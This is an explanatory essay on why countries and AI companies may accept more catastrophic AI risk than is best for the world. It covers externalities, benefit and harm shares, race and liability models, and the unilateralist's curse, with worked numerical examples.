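# Why countries and companies may accept more catastrophic AI risk than is best for the world

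## Risk tolerance, externalities and global public bads

A company or government that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must repeatedly decide whether to train a system more capable than the last. For example, a laboratory may expect its next system to earn tens of billions of dollars and speed up research in medicine and engineering, while its own staff put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Catastrophe here means an AI-caused disaster on a world scale, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The laboratory would keep a good part of the gain if all went well, but the loss from a catastrophe would fall on some eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no say in the decision. Economists want to know how much risk such a laboratory will take, and how that compares with the amount that would be best for the world.

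An actor's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept in return for the benefits it expects from AI. The term comes from risk management, where it is used more loosely. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an actor's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and NIST declines to prescribe a level. Writers also differ over whose tolerance they mean. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, apply the term to the organisation making the decision, while *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses it for the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. These two amounts may differ greatly. Here, "risk tolerance" always refers to the actor's tolerance.

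Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards once a system can do some dangerous thing. These thresholds don't include a probability of harm, but a developer still has a risk tolerance, because by releasing the system it accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one developer's framework promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without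 defining that level, and the framework scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. A factory owner, for example, pays the workers' wages but not for the fish that the factory's pollution kills downstream, and so thinks more about the wages. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) describes externalities as effects that spill outside the market and that prices fail to capture. They can be good or bad, and his example of a good one is new knowledge. AI development has both kinds, since outsiders bear much of the danger but also benefit from new medicines and cheaper software. Anyone who claims that laboratories take too much risk therefore has to weigh the harms to outsiders against the benefits.

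A country or company can be visibly cautious without having counted the harm to others. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI tools expose it to cyber breaches. The firm may deploy less AI than it would in a world without breaches, but it holds back only because of its own losses. When part of the loss falls on outsiders, it can therefore still deploy more than is best for society.

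Markets sometimes reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on top of a language model, and finds that competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. But the harms considered are toxicity, malicious use and misinformation. Customers can avoid a toxic chatbot by buying a better one, whereas choosing a careful supplier would not protect them from human extinction caused by a careless one.

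Catastrophic AI risk is a global public bad, meaning a harm that nobody in the world can escape and that is no smaller for one person because it also falls on others. It is the harmful counterpart of a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described a good that all enjoy in common, so that one person's consumption takes nothing away from anyone else's. A lighthouse is the usual example. Extinction cannot be divided among people the way toxic waste can, since a barrel of waste buried in one valley is not in the next.

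When a public bad is confined to one country, the difficulty is making the government serve the broad public rather than a few interests. Global public bads are harder to limit, as Nordhaus explains in the case of climate change. Even a perfectly democratic nation acting in its own interest would do very little, because most of the benefit of its restraint goes to other countries.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health to assess how well the comparison carries over to AI. Two differences from climate change matter here. Warming builds up from the small contributions of countless emitters, whereas one laboratory's decision might by itself change the chance of an AI catastrophe. And a large emitter may suffer only mildly from its own emissions, while the head of a laboratory that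 causes human extinction dies with everybody else. The deciding actor therefore has a real stake in safety, but a smaller one than the world's.

### Adding up everyone's losses

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should have. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, uses bread as an example of an ordinary good. Your loaf is worth nothing to anyone else, so you should buy bread until one more loaf is worth to you just what it costs to make. Each unit of a public good reaches everyone at once, so Samuelson's condition is that society should provide the good until the cost of one more unit equals the sum of what that unit is worth to each person. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes that pay for the good do not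 distort people's choices.

The total harm from a public bad is the sum of everyone's losses. Suppose a training run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, and each person would give up $1,000 to avoid that. A government that counts only its own 300 million citizens would weigh a $300 billion loss against its country's gain. Across all eight billion people, the loss is $8 trillion. (Most of the world could not pay $1,000 each, so this second figure is too high and only illustrates the arithmetic.) The world's gains must also be added up across everyone, including foreigners who benefit. The globally optimal level of risk, which may be above zero, is the point where a small increase would add as much to the world's losses as to its gains.

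Economists often assign this calculation to a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses and picks the best option. No such planner exists in practice, and Nordhaus notes that international law gives a majority of countries no means of making the others share in managing a global externality. The planner is only a standard of comparison, but it is useful because it gives "too much risk" a definite meaning.

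*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a compact example, with two players racing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. A race, in general, is a contest in which arriving first brings a prize, so that each actor gains by being faster than its rivals. Call the cost of deployment *I*, the chance that deployment turns out safe *π*, and the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe *D*. The leader should deploy, for its own good, only if the prize is worth more than the first of these amounts. The planner would wait for the second:

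$$V_{\text{leader}} = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{planner}} = \frac{I + 2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

The planner's condition differs from the leader's only by the factor of 2, because a catastrophe ruins both players and the leader counts only its own loss. If *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and the chance of safety is 90%, the leader deploys once the prize exceeds about 2.2, while the planner would wait until it exceeds about 3.3. So the leader deploys too early even though it fully accounts for its own ruin.

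This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If a safe deployment were instead worth as much to the loser as to the winner, the planner would count the prize twice too. Its threshold would then drop to about 1.7, below the leader's, and the leader would be too cautious. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which case is closer to reality, which depends on how an actor's share of the benefits compares with its share of the harm.

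### When the best choice depends on a rival

A laboratory's best move usually depends on what other laboratories do. For example, two laboratories might each be choosing whether to test a new system for six more months or release it now. If both test, each gets a payoff of 10, after subtracting its own expected loss from catastrophe. If only one releases, it gets 14 and the other gets 3. If both release, each gets 6.

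Each laboratory does better to release, whatever its rival does. If the rival does not release, releasing yields 14 instead of 10, and if the rival does, it yields 6 instead of 3. Both therefore release and get 6 each, though they would get 10 each if neither released. Neither has made a mistake, because this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. These payoffs do not include the effects on people outside the two laboratories.

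Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a sharper form of this trap in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Different payoffs would give a different equilibrium. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

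### Three levels of risk

In this literature, "risk" can mean the risk an actor actually runs, the risk it would run if it calculated its own interest correctly, or the risk that would be best for the world. Switching between these meanings leads to faulty arguments, so a made-up numerical example follows.

A laboratory might release a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe while its staff believe the chance is 1%. If they knew the true risk and considered only the laboratory's own gains and losses, given what its rivals were doing, they would accept a risk of at most 2%. If the best level for the world is 0.1%, the laboratory is taking 4.9 percentage points too much risk. Three of those points come from the staff's underestimate, and the other 1.9 come from harm to others that the laboratory has no reason to count.

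The split matters because the two parts need different remedies. Better testing could show the staff that they have underestimated the danger, and they would then cut the risk to 2% for their own sake, but no further. Cutting it from 2% to 0.1% requires changing what the laboratory gains and loses, through a tax, a liability rule, a payment or a treaty. A laboratory can also overestimate the danger, in which case it may take less risk than is good for it, and conceivably less than is good for the world.

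Countries and companies may accept too much AI risk partly because they misjudge it, and not only because others would bear much of the harm. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI competition as a failure of coordination. Its argument requires actors to take catastrophic risk into account when they decide, and it concedes that this premise is "more tenuous" than the claim that the risk is large. If decision-makers dismiss the danger, or believe they can control whatever they build, they will see an ordinary contest that wastes money rather than one that could end in shared catastrophe. Explaining reckless conduct wholly by externalities therefore assumes that decision-makers understand the risk they are taking.

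### What "optimal" takes for granted

*Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus* (Kelleher, 2019) opens with a warning from the economist Kenneth Arrow that anyone who calls a state of affairs optimal is implicitly recommending it. The quality of that recommendation depends on the choices behind it.

Whose welfare counts is one such choice. A planner for a single country leaves out foreigners. A planner for everyone now alive leaves out future people, and since extinction would mean that they never exist, including them can make the loss enormously larger. (It can enlarge the gain from safe AI as well.)

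Deciding how much AI risk to accept also requires putting a monetary value on lives. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses American policymakers' figure of about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. The value is lower in poorer countries because people there can pay less. A planner who adds up willingness to pay across the world therefore gives less weight to a death in a poor country than to one in a rich country. This planner will reach a different optimum from one who values all lives equally, even if they agree on the facts, and no measurement can settle which of them is right.

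Weighing costs against benefits may also be the wrong method. Ziosi and colleagues say that it is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain settings and to harms that nobody can quantify. NIST advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development should cease in a safe manner until developers can manage them sufficiently. This advice seems to allow no exception for large benefits, but someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" means, and therefore how much risk is too much.

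### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical models can show that certain assumptions lead to a gap between private and global interests, but not that those assumptions hold. In the two-player example above, for instance, assuming that the loser shares the prize changes the sign of the result. Simulations put numbers into such models to estimate the size of the gap, which is useful as long as readers remember where the numbers came from. Cost-benefit estimates put a number on the level of risk that is best for the world, and they depend on choices about whose lives count and how much.

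Only laboratory experiments let researchers change one incentive at a time and watch real people respond, though the participants play for small sums and face no real danger. Surveys reach the public, experts and sometimes the leaders of AI companies, but their questions are easy to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions. The experts still put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. These estimates show how likely the experts think harm is, not how much of it they would accept.

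Observed conduct has the advantage that whoever made the choice had to give something up for it. But it doesn't separate how much risk an actor will tolerate from how much risk it believes there is. A company that releases a dangerous system may be willing to run a 5% risk, or may sincerely think the risk is 0.5%, and outsiders can't tell which.

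## The basic model: a share of the benefits against a share of the harm

A country or company can take too much risk even when it has no rival. Suppose a single actor chooses the probability of catastrophe, *p*, that it accepts from an AI project, and knows this probability exactly. Accepting more risk brings more benefit, because the actor can train more capable systems and release them sooner. If the total benefit to the world is *B(p)* and the world's loss from a catastrophe is *D*, the world's expected net gain is *B(p)* − *pD*.

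The actor gets only part of that benefit and suffers only part of that loss. Its benefit share, *b*, is the fraction of the world's gain that it captures, and its harm share, *h*, is the fraction of the world's loss that it counts as its own. Its own expected net gain is therefore *bB(p)* − *phD*. The actor does best where a little more risk would add as much to its losses as to its gains, and the same goes for the world. If *B′(p)* is the extra benefit per unit of extra risk, the two conditions are:

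$$\text{World: } B'(p) = D \qquad\qquad \text{Actor: } bB'(p) = hD$$

Dividing the actor's condition by *b* gives *B′(p)* = (*h*/*b*)*D*. The actor therefore chooses the risk that would be best for the world if a catastrophe were *h*/*b* times as bad as it really is. An actor that captures 40% of the gain and counts 4% of the loss acts as though the catastrophe were a tenth as bad. If *b* equals *h*, the two shares cancel and even a completely selfish actor chooses the globally optimal risk, whether its shares are both 1% or both 90%.

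The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh makes a similar point without the algebra in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argues that firms and states capture much of the upside of a frontier technology and bear only a fraction of the downside. Bearing a small fraction of the downside leads them to take excessive risk only if they capture a larger fraction of the upside.

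The two-player race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is a special case of this model. The winner takes the whole prize (*b* = 1) and suffers half of the total ruin (*h* = 1/2), so *b*/*h* is 2. The planner's condition and the leader's differed by this same factor.

### Two illustrative calculations

As a made-up example, suppose *b* is 0.4, *h* is 0.04, and the actor can only run a project or cancel it. The project is worth 1 unit to the world, and a catastrophe would cost the world 100. The project is worth the risk to the world only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The actor stands to gain 0.4 and to lose 4, so it will accept any risk up to 10%. At a risk of 5%, the project's expected value is 0.2 for the actor and −4 for the world.

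(This assumes that the benefits arrive whether or not a catastrophe follows. If a catastrophe wiped out the benefits too, the thresholds would be 0.99% and 9.1%, which is much the same.)

If a country with 4% of the world's people gets 40% of the benefit, each of its citizens gains ten times the world average. The other 96% of people share the remaining 60%, so each gains a little over six-tenths of the average. Everyone runs the same risk of dying. Citizens would accept a 10% risk for what they get, but outsiders would accept only about 0.6%. The world's threshold of 1% lies between the two, and is closer to the outsiders' because there are so many more of them.

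Most real decisions are about how much risk to take rather than whether to take any. Suppose that *B(p)* = 6√*p*, so benefits rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and that *D* is again 100. The extra benefit per unit of added risk is 3/√*p*. Setting this equal to 100 gives √*p* = 0.03, so the globally optimal risk is 0.09%. The actor sets 0.4 × 3/√*p* equal to 4, so √*p* = 0.3 and it accepts a 9% risk.

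The gap is now a hundredfold, although *b*/*h* is still 10. When benefits grow with the square root of risk, they level off slowly, so an actor that underweights the harm takes on much more risk before the extra benefit stops being worth it. If benefits grow as *p* to the power *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, the actor's risk exceeds the world's optimum by a factor of (*b*/*h*) to the power 1/(1 − *a*). With *a* at one quarter, the factor would be about 22. Nobody knows the true shape of this curve for AI, so *b*/*h* can show whether an actor takes too much or too little risk much more reliably than it can show by how much.

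At the world's optimum, the benefits are worth 0.18 and the expected loss is 0.09, for a net gain of 0.09. At the actor's preferred risk, the benefits are worth 1.8 but the expected loss is 9, so the world is 7.2 worse off than if nobody had built anything. The actor still comes out 0.36 ahead. (Everyone else loses 7.56, so in principle they could afford to pay the actor to stop.)

An actor can also reduce risk by spending money on safety, but its incentive to do so is even weaker than its incentive to hold back. Leigh observes that spending on capability yields private gains, while spending on safety yields largely social ones. Suppose an actor pays the full 1-unit cost of a safety measure. The measure is worthwhile for the world if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. But the actor itself would lose only 4 units in a catastrophe, so it breaks even only if the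 measure cuts the chance by 25 points. The distortion is 1/*h*, or 25, rather than *b*/*h*, because the actor pays the full cost of safety but gives up only its share of the benefit when it holds back.

### A nation that would die with everyone else

Critics sometimes answer that the people building AI would be killed along with everyone else, and that this gives them enough reason to be careful. They are right that a nation facing extinction counts its own loss in full. A harm share of 0.04 means that the nation's citizens, all of whom would die, are 4% of humanity. It doesn't mean that the nation treats its own destruction as only 4% as bad as it is.

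The risk of death to a country's own people can be enough to justify large sacrifices. As Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use this kind of self-interest to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant domains) could suit even rival superpowers. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and let the harm from losing control be any multiple of that. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. A state that believes the harm is large enough prefers to pause for its own sake.

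A state that has no rival, and gains and loses nothing by pausing, will refuse to build superintelligence at a 15% risk if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad for it as success is good. Self-interest can therefore stop a reckless project, but it may not stop one soon enough for everyone else. If success is worth 1 to the state and catastrophe is five times as bad, the state goes ahead with an expected gain of 0.1, even though it has correctly counted its own extinction. With the shares used above, the world would gain 2.5 from success and lose 125 from catastrophe, so its expected loss is about 16.6.

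The model so far treats the nation as one person, but its leaders may count only part of the national loss when they decide. A company's owners may count even less, because limited liability caps what they can lose. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* adds that AI's benefits are immediate and tangible while its danger is long-term and hard to pin down, and that politicians tend to favour short-term gains. If a government gave the later loss only half its proper weight, *h* would fall from 0.04 to 0.02 and the yes-or-no threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. Counting future generations enlarges *D*, but if each nation counts only its own descendants, *h* stays about the same.

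### Counting people or counting income

The harm share of 0.04 is roughly the United States' share of the world's population, so it counts every death as equally bad. Measuring harm by willingness to pay instead would make a country's harm share equal to its share of world income, if willingness to pay rises in proportion to income.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people but about a quarter of its income at market exchange rates. Adjusting for the lower cost of living in poorer countries reduces its share to about 15%. China has about 17% of the world's people and a similar share of its income at market rates. The table keeps *b* at an assumed 0.4 for both countries.

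| Country and measure of harm | *h* | *b*/*h* | Risk accepted if the world's threshold is 1% | Risk accepted if the optimum on the curve is 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, population | 0.04 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| United States, income at market rates | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.23% |
| United States, income adjusted for prices | 0.15 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.64% |
| China, population or income at market rates | 0.17 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 0.5% |

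For the United States, then, measuring harm by income at market rates removes most of the gap. For China it makes almost no difference.

But the table is easy to misread, because it holds the world's loss at 100 throughout. Changing the weights on foreigners' lives doesn't make the American government more careful, because its own loss is 4 units in either case. Those 4 units are 4% of a world loss of 100 without income weighting, and 25% of a world loss of 16 with it. The government therefore still accepts a risk of 9%, while the globally optimal risk rises from 0.09% to 3.5%. The ratio between the two is then about 2.6, as the table implies. Income weighting narrows the gap by lowering the standard of caution, which won't reassure someone who thinks that all lives count equally.

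### Benefits that reach everyone else

A benefit share of 0.4 may be much too high. Most of the benefit of a new technology usually goes to people who didn't invent it, because competitors copy the product and prices fall. In a 2004 paper on the profits from innovation, Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001.

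Suppose an AI laboratory captured 2.2% of the benefits and counted every American death as its own loss. Then *b*/*h* would be 0.55, and the laboratory would refuse projects with a risk above 0.55%, even though the world's threshold was 1%. An actor is too cautious whenever its share of the benefits is smaller than its share of the harm.

A private laboratory has no such duty, however. If it counted only the lives of 5,000 employees, its harm share would be less than one in a million and *b*/*h* would be about 35,000. So Nordhaus's figure doesn't show that AI companies will be cautious, because a company that captures very little of the value it creates can still count a far smaller share of the harm.

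The figure matters more for countries, because a country also benefits when its own citizens are the customers. Suppose the developers are all American and keep 2.2% of the benefits, while the other 97.8% goes to customers worldwide in proportion to income. Americans would receive a quarter of the customers' gains, which would bring the American benefit share to about 0.27. The ratio *b*/*h* is then 1.07 if harm is also measured by income, which almost removes the distortion, but 6.7 if harm is measured by population. If the customers' gains were instead spread evenly across everyone alive, as they might be with a cheap cure for a common disease, the American benefit share would be about 0.06, and *b*/*h* would be 1.5 with harm measured by population. For *b* to reach 0.4, Americans would have to receive almost 39% of the customers' gains.

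This seems to me the most serious weakness in the basic model's argument that countries and companies will accept too much risk, but there are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Nordhaus's figure.

This average covers half a century of ordinary inventions, and a country that reached very powerful AI first might be able to keep far more of the value, or use it to dominate others. The model also depends on the extra benefit from taking extra risk, which may be divided differently from the rest. Cheap translation and better medicines may reach the whole world from systems that carry little danger, while the riskiest step brings a military or commercial lead that benefits mainly the country taking it. In that case, *b* would be low on average but high for the risky step the country is deciding whether to take.

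Countries that build no advanced AI are the most likely to be too cautious. For example, a country might have 1% of the world's people, stand to receive 0.5% of the benefits, and be able to block a project because it makes equipment the project needs. It would block any project with a risk above 0.5%, so the world would lose some worthwhile projects. On the square-root curve, an actor with the same ratio would choose a risk of about 0.02%, and the world would lose a quarter of the 0.09 units it could have gained. That loss is far smaller than the 7.29 units lost when the actor with a ratio of 10 chooses the risk. The difference arises because the example assumes a catastrophe much larger than anything AI could provide. If the benefits were enormous, the world could also lose a great deal through excessive caution.

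### When any one actor can cause the catastrophe

With several actors instead of one, it matters how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that the total supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. For some goods, the smallest contribution sets the total instead, which he called the weakest-link rule. For example, if each family on a low island builds the stretch of flood wall in front of its own house, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Under the opposite rule, best-shot, only the largest contribution counts, as when a single successful mission deflects an asteroid.

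Safety from an AI catastrophe resembles the flood wall if any one developer can cause the disaster. Suppose that four of five actors each run an independent risk of 0.09% and the fifth runs a risk of 9%. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 9.3%, nearly all of it due to the fifth, so eliminating the other four risks would hardly help. The comparison is inexact because separate risks also accumulate. If all five ran a risk of 9%, the total would be 38%, so the number of careless actors matters as well as how careless the worst one is.

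*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a smaller disaster, an accident that wrecks the AI industry as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. One careless developer could cause such an accident, and its competitors would bear most of the losses. Adding more developers makes an accident more likely. The paper therefore predicts that developers will take much less care than is efficient, but it also argues that they have a reason to police one another, since each has so much to lose from the others' mistakes.

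Some experimental evidence supports this more hopeful view. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* argued that people should free-ride least, or leave the least work to others, under the weakest-link rule, because nobody else's effort can make up for a shortfall in yours. Their experiments strongly confirmed this prediction. But that logic gives an actor a reason to match the others' safety only up to the level it wants for itself. An actor whose *b*/*h* is 10 is content with a 9% risk, and the others' caution gives it no reason to want a lower one.

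### The unilateralist's curse

Having many actors can raise the risk even when all of them care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can launch a project alone. Each member estimates the project's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. A harmful project therefore goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. The outcome depends on the most optimistic member, whose overestimate is likely to be greater in a larger group.

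If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *q* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

If five actors each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project beneficial, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In one of the paper's examples, the project's harm equals one standard deviation of the actors' errors, so each actor has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. With four actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 50%.

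One of the paper's historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the nineteenth century, and only one of them had to be optimistic about the result for it to happen. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

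The curse is separate from the distortion caused by *b* and *h*, and would remain if the two shares were equal. Making actors pay for the harm they do to others would not remove it, because these actors already give that harm its full weight but misjudge its size. Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors pool their information, defer to a majority vote, or discount their own optimism. An actor working alone can discount its optimism by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, four such actors should each proceed only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. American microbiologists set a precedent for a collective pause in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension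 held until they met at Asilomar the following February.

The same arithmetic can work in the world's favour. If a project is good and each of the five actors has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all five reject it is only 0.03%, compared with 20% for a single decision-maker. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this kind of objection and notes that even the curse's proponents concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Much progress has come from dissidents whom a vote of their peers would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

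The historical record is a weak guide for AI, because the inventions that turned out badly left people alive to correct the mistake. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because AI developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their errors are likely to be similar. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance that someone wrongly proceeds would fall from 67% back to 20%, but a majority vote would then offer no protection.

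## Why a company's risk tolerance can exceed its country's

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but nothing more. This rule, known as limited liability, makes people willing to invest in businesses they don't run, and it usually does little harm because few accidents cost more than the company is worth. An AI catastrophe could cost far more. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so even if the courts held it responsible for every dollar, it could expect to pay at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. (If everyone died, no court would collect anything, but the shareholders would still lose the company, so the figure is the same.)

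A valuation of $1 trillion is realistic. A planned share offering could value the AI company Anthropic at nearly that much, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026).

The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. An uninsured driver with no savings is judgment-proof, so the problem doesn't depend on company law. Shavell showed that judgment-proof parties take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. In the example, a safety measure that halved the chance of catastrophe would reduce the world's expected harm by $500 billion but the company's expected loss by only $5 billion, so the company would refuse to pay $6 billion for it. The company also has no financial reason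 to make a very large catastrophe smaller, because $2 trillion of harm would bankrupt it just as surely as $100 trillion.

Bankruptcy limits a company's losses but not its country's. Suppose the company's project is worth $2 trillion to the world, including $800 billion to its home country, of which the company keeps $200 billion. If the country would suffer $25 trillion of the $100 trillion in harm from a catastrophe, it should accept a risk of up to 3.2%, compared with 2% for the world. The company can lose only $1 trillion, so it will accept a risk of up to 20%.

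The company tolerates more risk than its country because it gets a quarter of the country's gain but suffers only 4% of the country's loss. If the company instead kept only 2.2% of the project's value, Nordhaus's average for American innovators, its threshold would fall to 4.4%. And if the country counted only 4% of the world's harm, in line with the American share of world population, its threshold would rise to 20%. The company would then be more cautious than the country.

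### Liability and the temptation to go first

Making a company pay for all the harm it causes could make it too careful, because it doesn't collect all the benefit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how much it should pay. They begin with a single company that earns a profit of 1 from a safe system, while its customers gain *C*. An unsafe system does harm *D*, of which the company pays *L*. The company's interests match society's only if:

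$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}$$

The company's share of the harm then equals its share of the benefit, as in the basic model. A company that keeps 10% of the benefit should pay 10% of the harm. For harm of $100 trillion, that is $10 trillion, ten times what the company in the example owns. No liability rule could collect that much without insurance or some other source of money.

Competition can lead companies to release AI systems too early even when liability is set correctly. Choi and colleagues add a second company to their model and let each choose between releasing its system now and testing it first. A company that releases early keeps a larger share of the market later. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after the first harm, so it covers only catastrophes that society survives.

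An example with invented numbers for the model shows the temptation to release first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two companies' systems share a dangerous flaw, which testing would certainly reveal. A company that monopolises the market earns 1 in each of two periods if its system is safe, and would owe 10 if it isn't. Two companies that release together split the profits and the liability equally, but one that releases first keeps 80% of the later market.

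If both companies test, each expects to earn 0.45. If only one releases immediately, it expects 0.62 and its rival 0.18. If both release immediately, each expects 0.40. Each company does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both take a 10% risk that testing would have removed, and both expect to earn less than if they had tested.

A company gains most from getting ahead of a rival when the rival also has a product that works. Choi and colleagues therefore find that companies are more likely to rush when their systems resemble each other, as they do when many developers use similar methods. But in their model, a company may also wait too long if testing is unreliable, hoping that a rival will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. When the danger is great enough, neither company releases early, with or without competition.

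### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues look at an earlier stage, when firms are still trying to build AGI. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety reduces the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe ("doom" in their paper), but slows the firm down and makes it less likely to build AGI first.

A simpler model with invented numbers has much the same structure. An industry has 2 units of resources, which *N* firms share equally. Each firm spends *s* on speed and *a* on safety, and its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If it wins, the chance that its AGI is safe is *a* to the power 0.1, which reaches certainty at 1 unit. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 9, so success is worth having only if the risk is below 10%. In the Nash equilibrium, each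 firm stops moving resources from safety to speed when:

$$\frac{N-1}{Ns} = \frac{1}{a}$$

The left side is the proportional gain in the firm's chance of winning from a little more speed. The right side is the proportional fall in its chance of being safe, 0.1/*a*, multiplied by ten because in a catastrophe the winner would lose its prize of 1 as well as the 9. In the solution, each firm devotes a fraction (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1) of its resources to speed.

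| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe, with 2 units shared by all | Expected value of success to the winner, with 2 units shared by all | Risk of catastrophe, with 1 unit for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 4.0% | 0.60 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 8.8% | 0.12 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 43% | 11.8% | −0.18 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 44% | 14.0% | −0.40 | 5.7% |

Adding firms to an industry shifts resources towards speed because a smaller firm has more share left to gain. A firm with a fifth of the industry's total speed can still gain the other four-fifths, compared with only half for a firm that already has half. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same result in their own model, where splitting the industry among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

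In the table, the critical market size lies between three and four firms. Above that size, firms race even though winning has negative expected value. With four firms, the winner can expect to lose 0.18, yet no firm drops out, because a firm that quit would still face the catastrophe if a rival caused one. If its rivals carried on as before, a firm could expect to lose 1.06 by quitting and 0.84 by racing.

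Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said firms suffer the consequences whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology, and why they ask for regulation. Each firm might prefer a slower race but lose too much by slowing down alone, in which case it would welcome a limit that binds every competitor equally. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) covers one such appeal for regulation. A firm that makes one may be acting in the public interest, but the model shows that it could also have a selfish reason.

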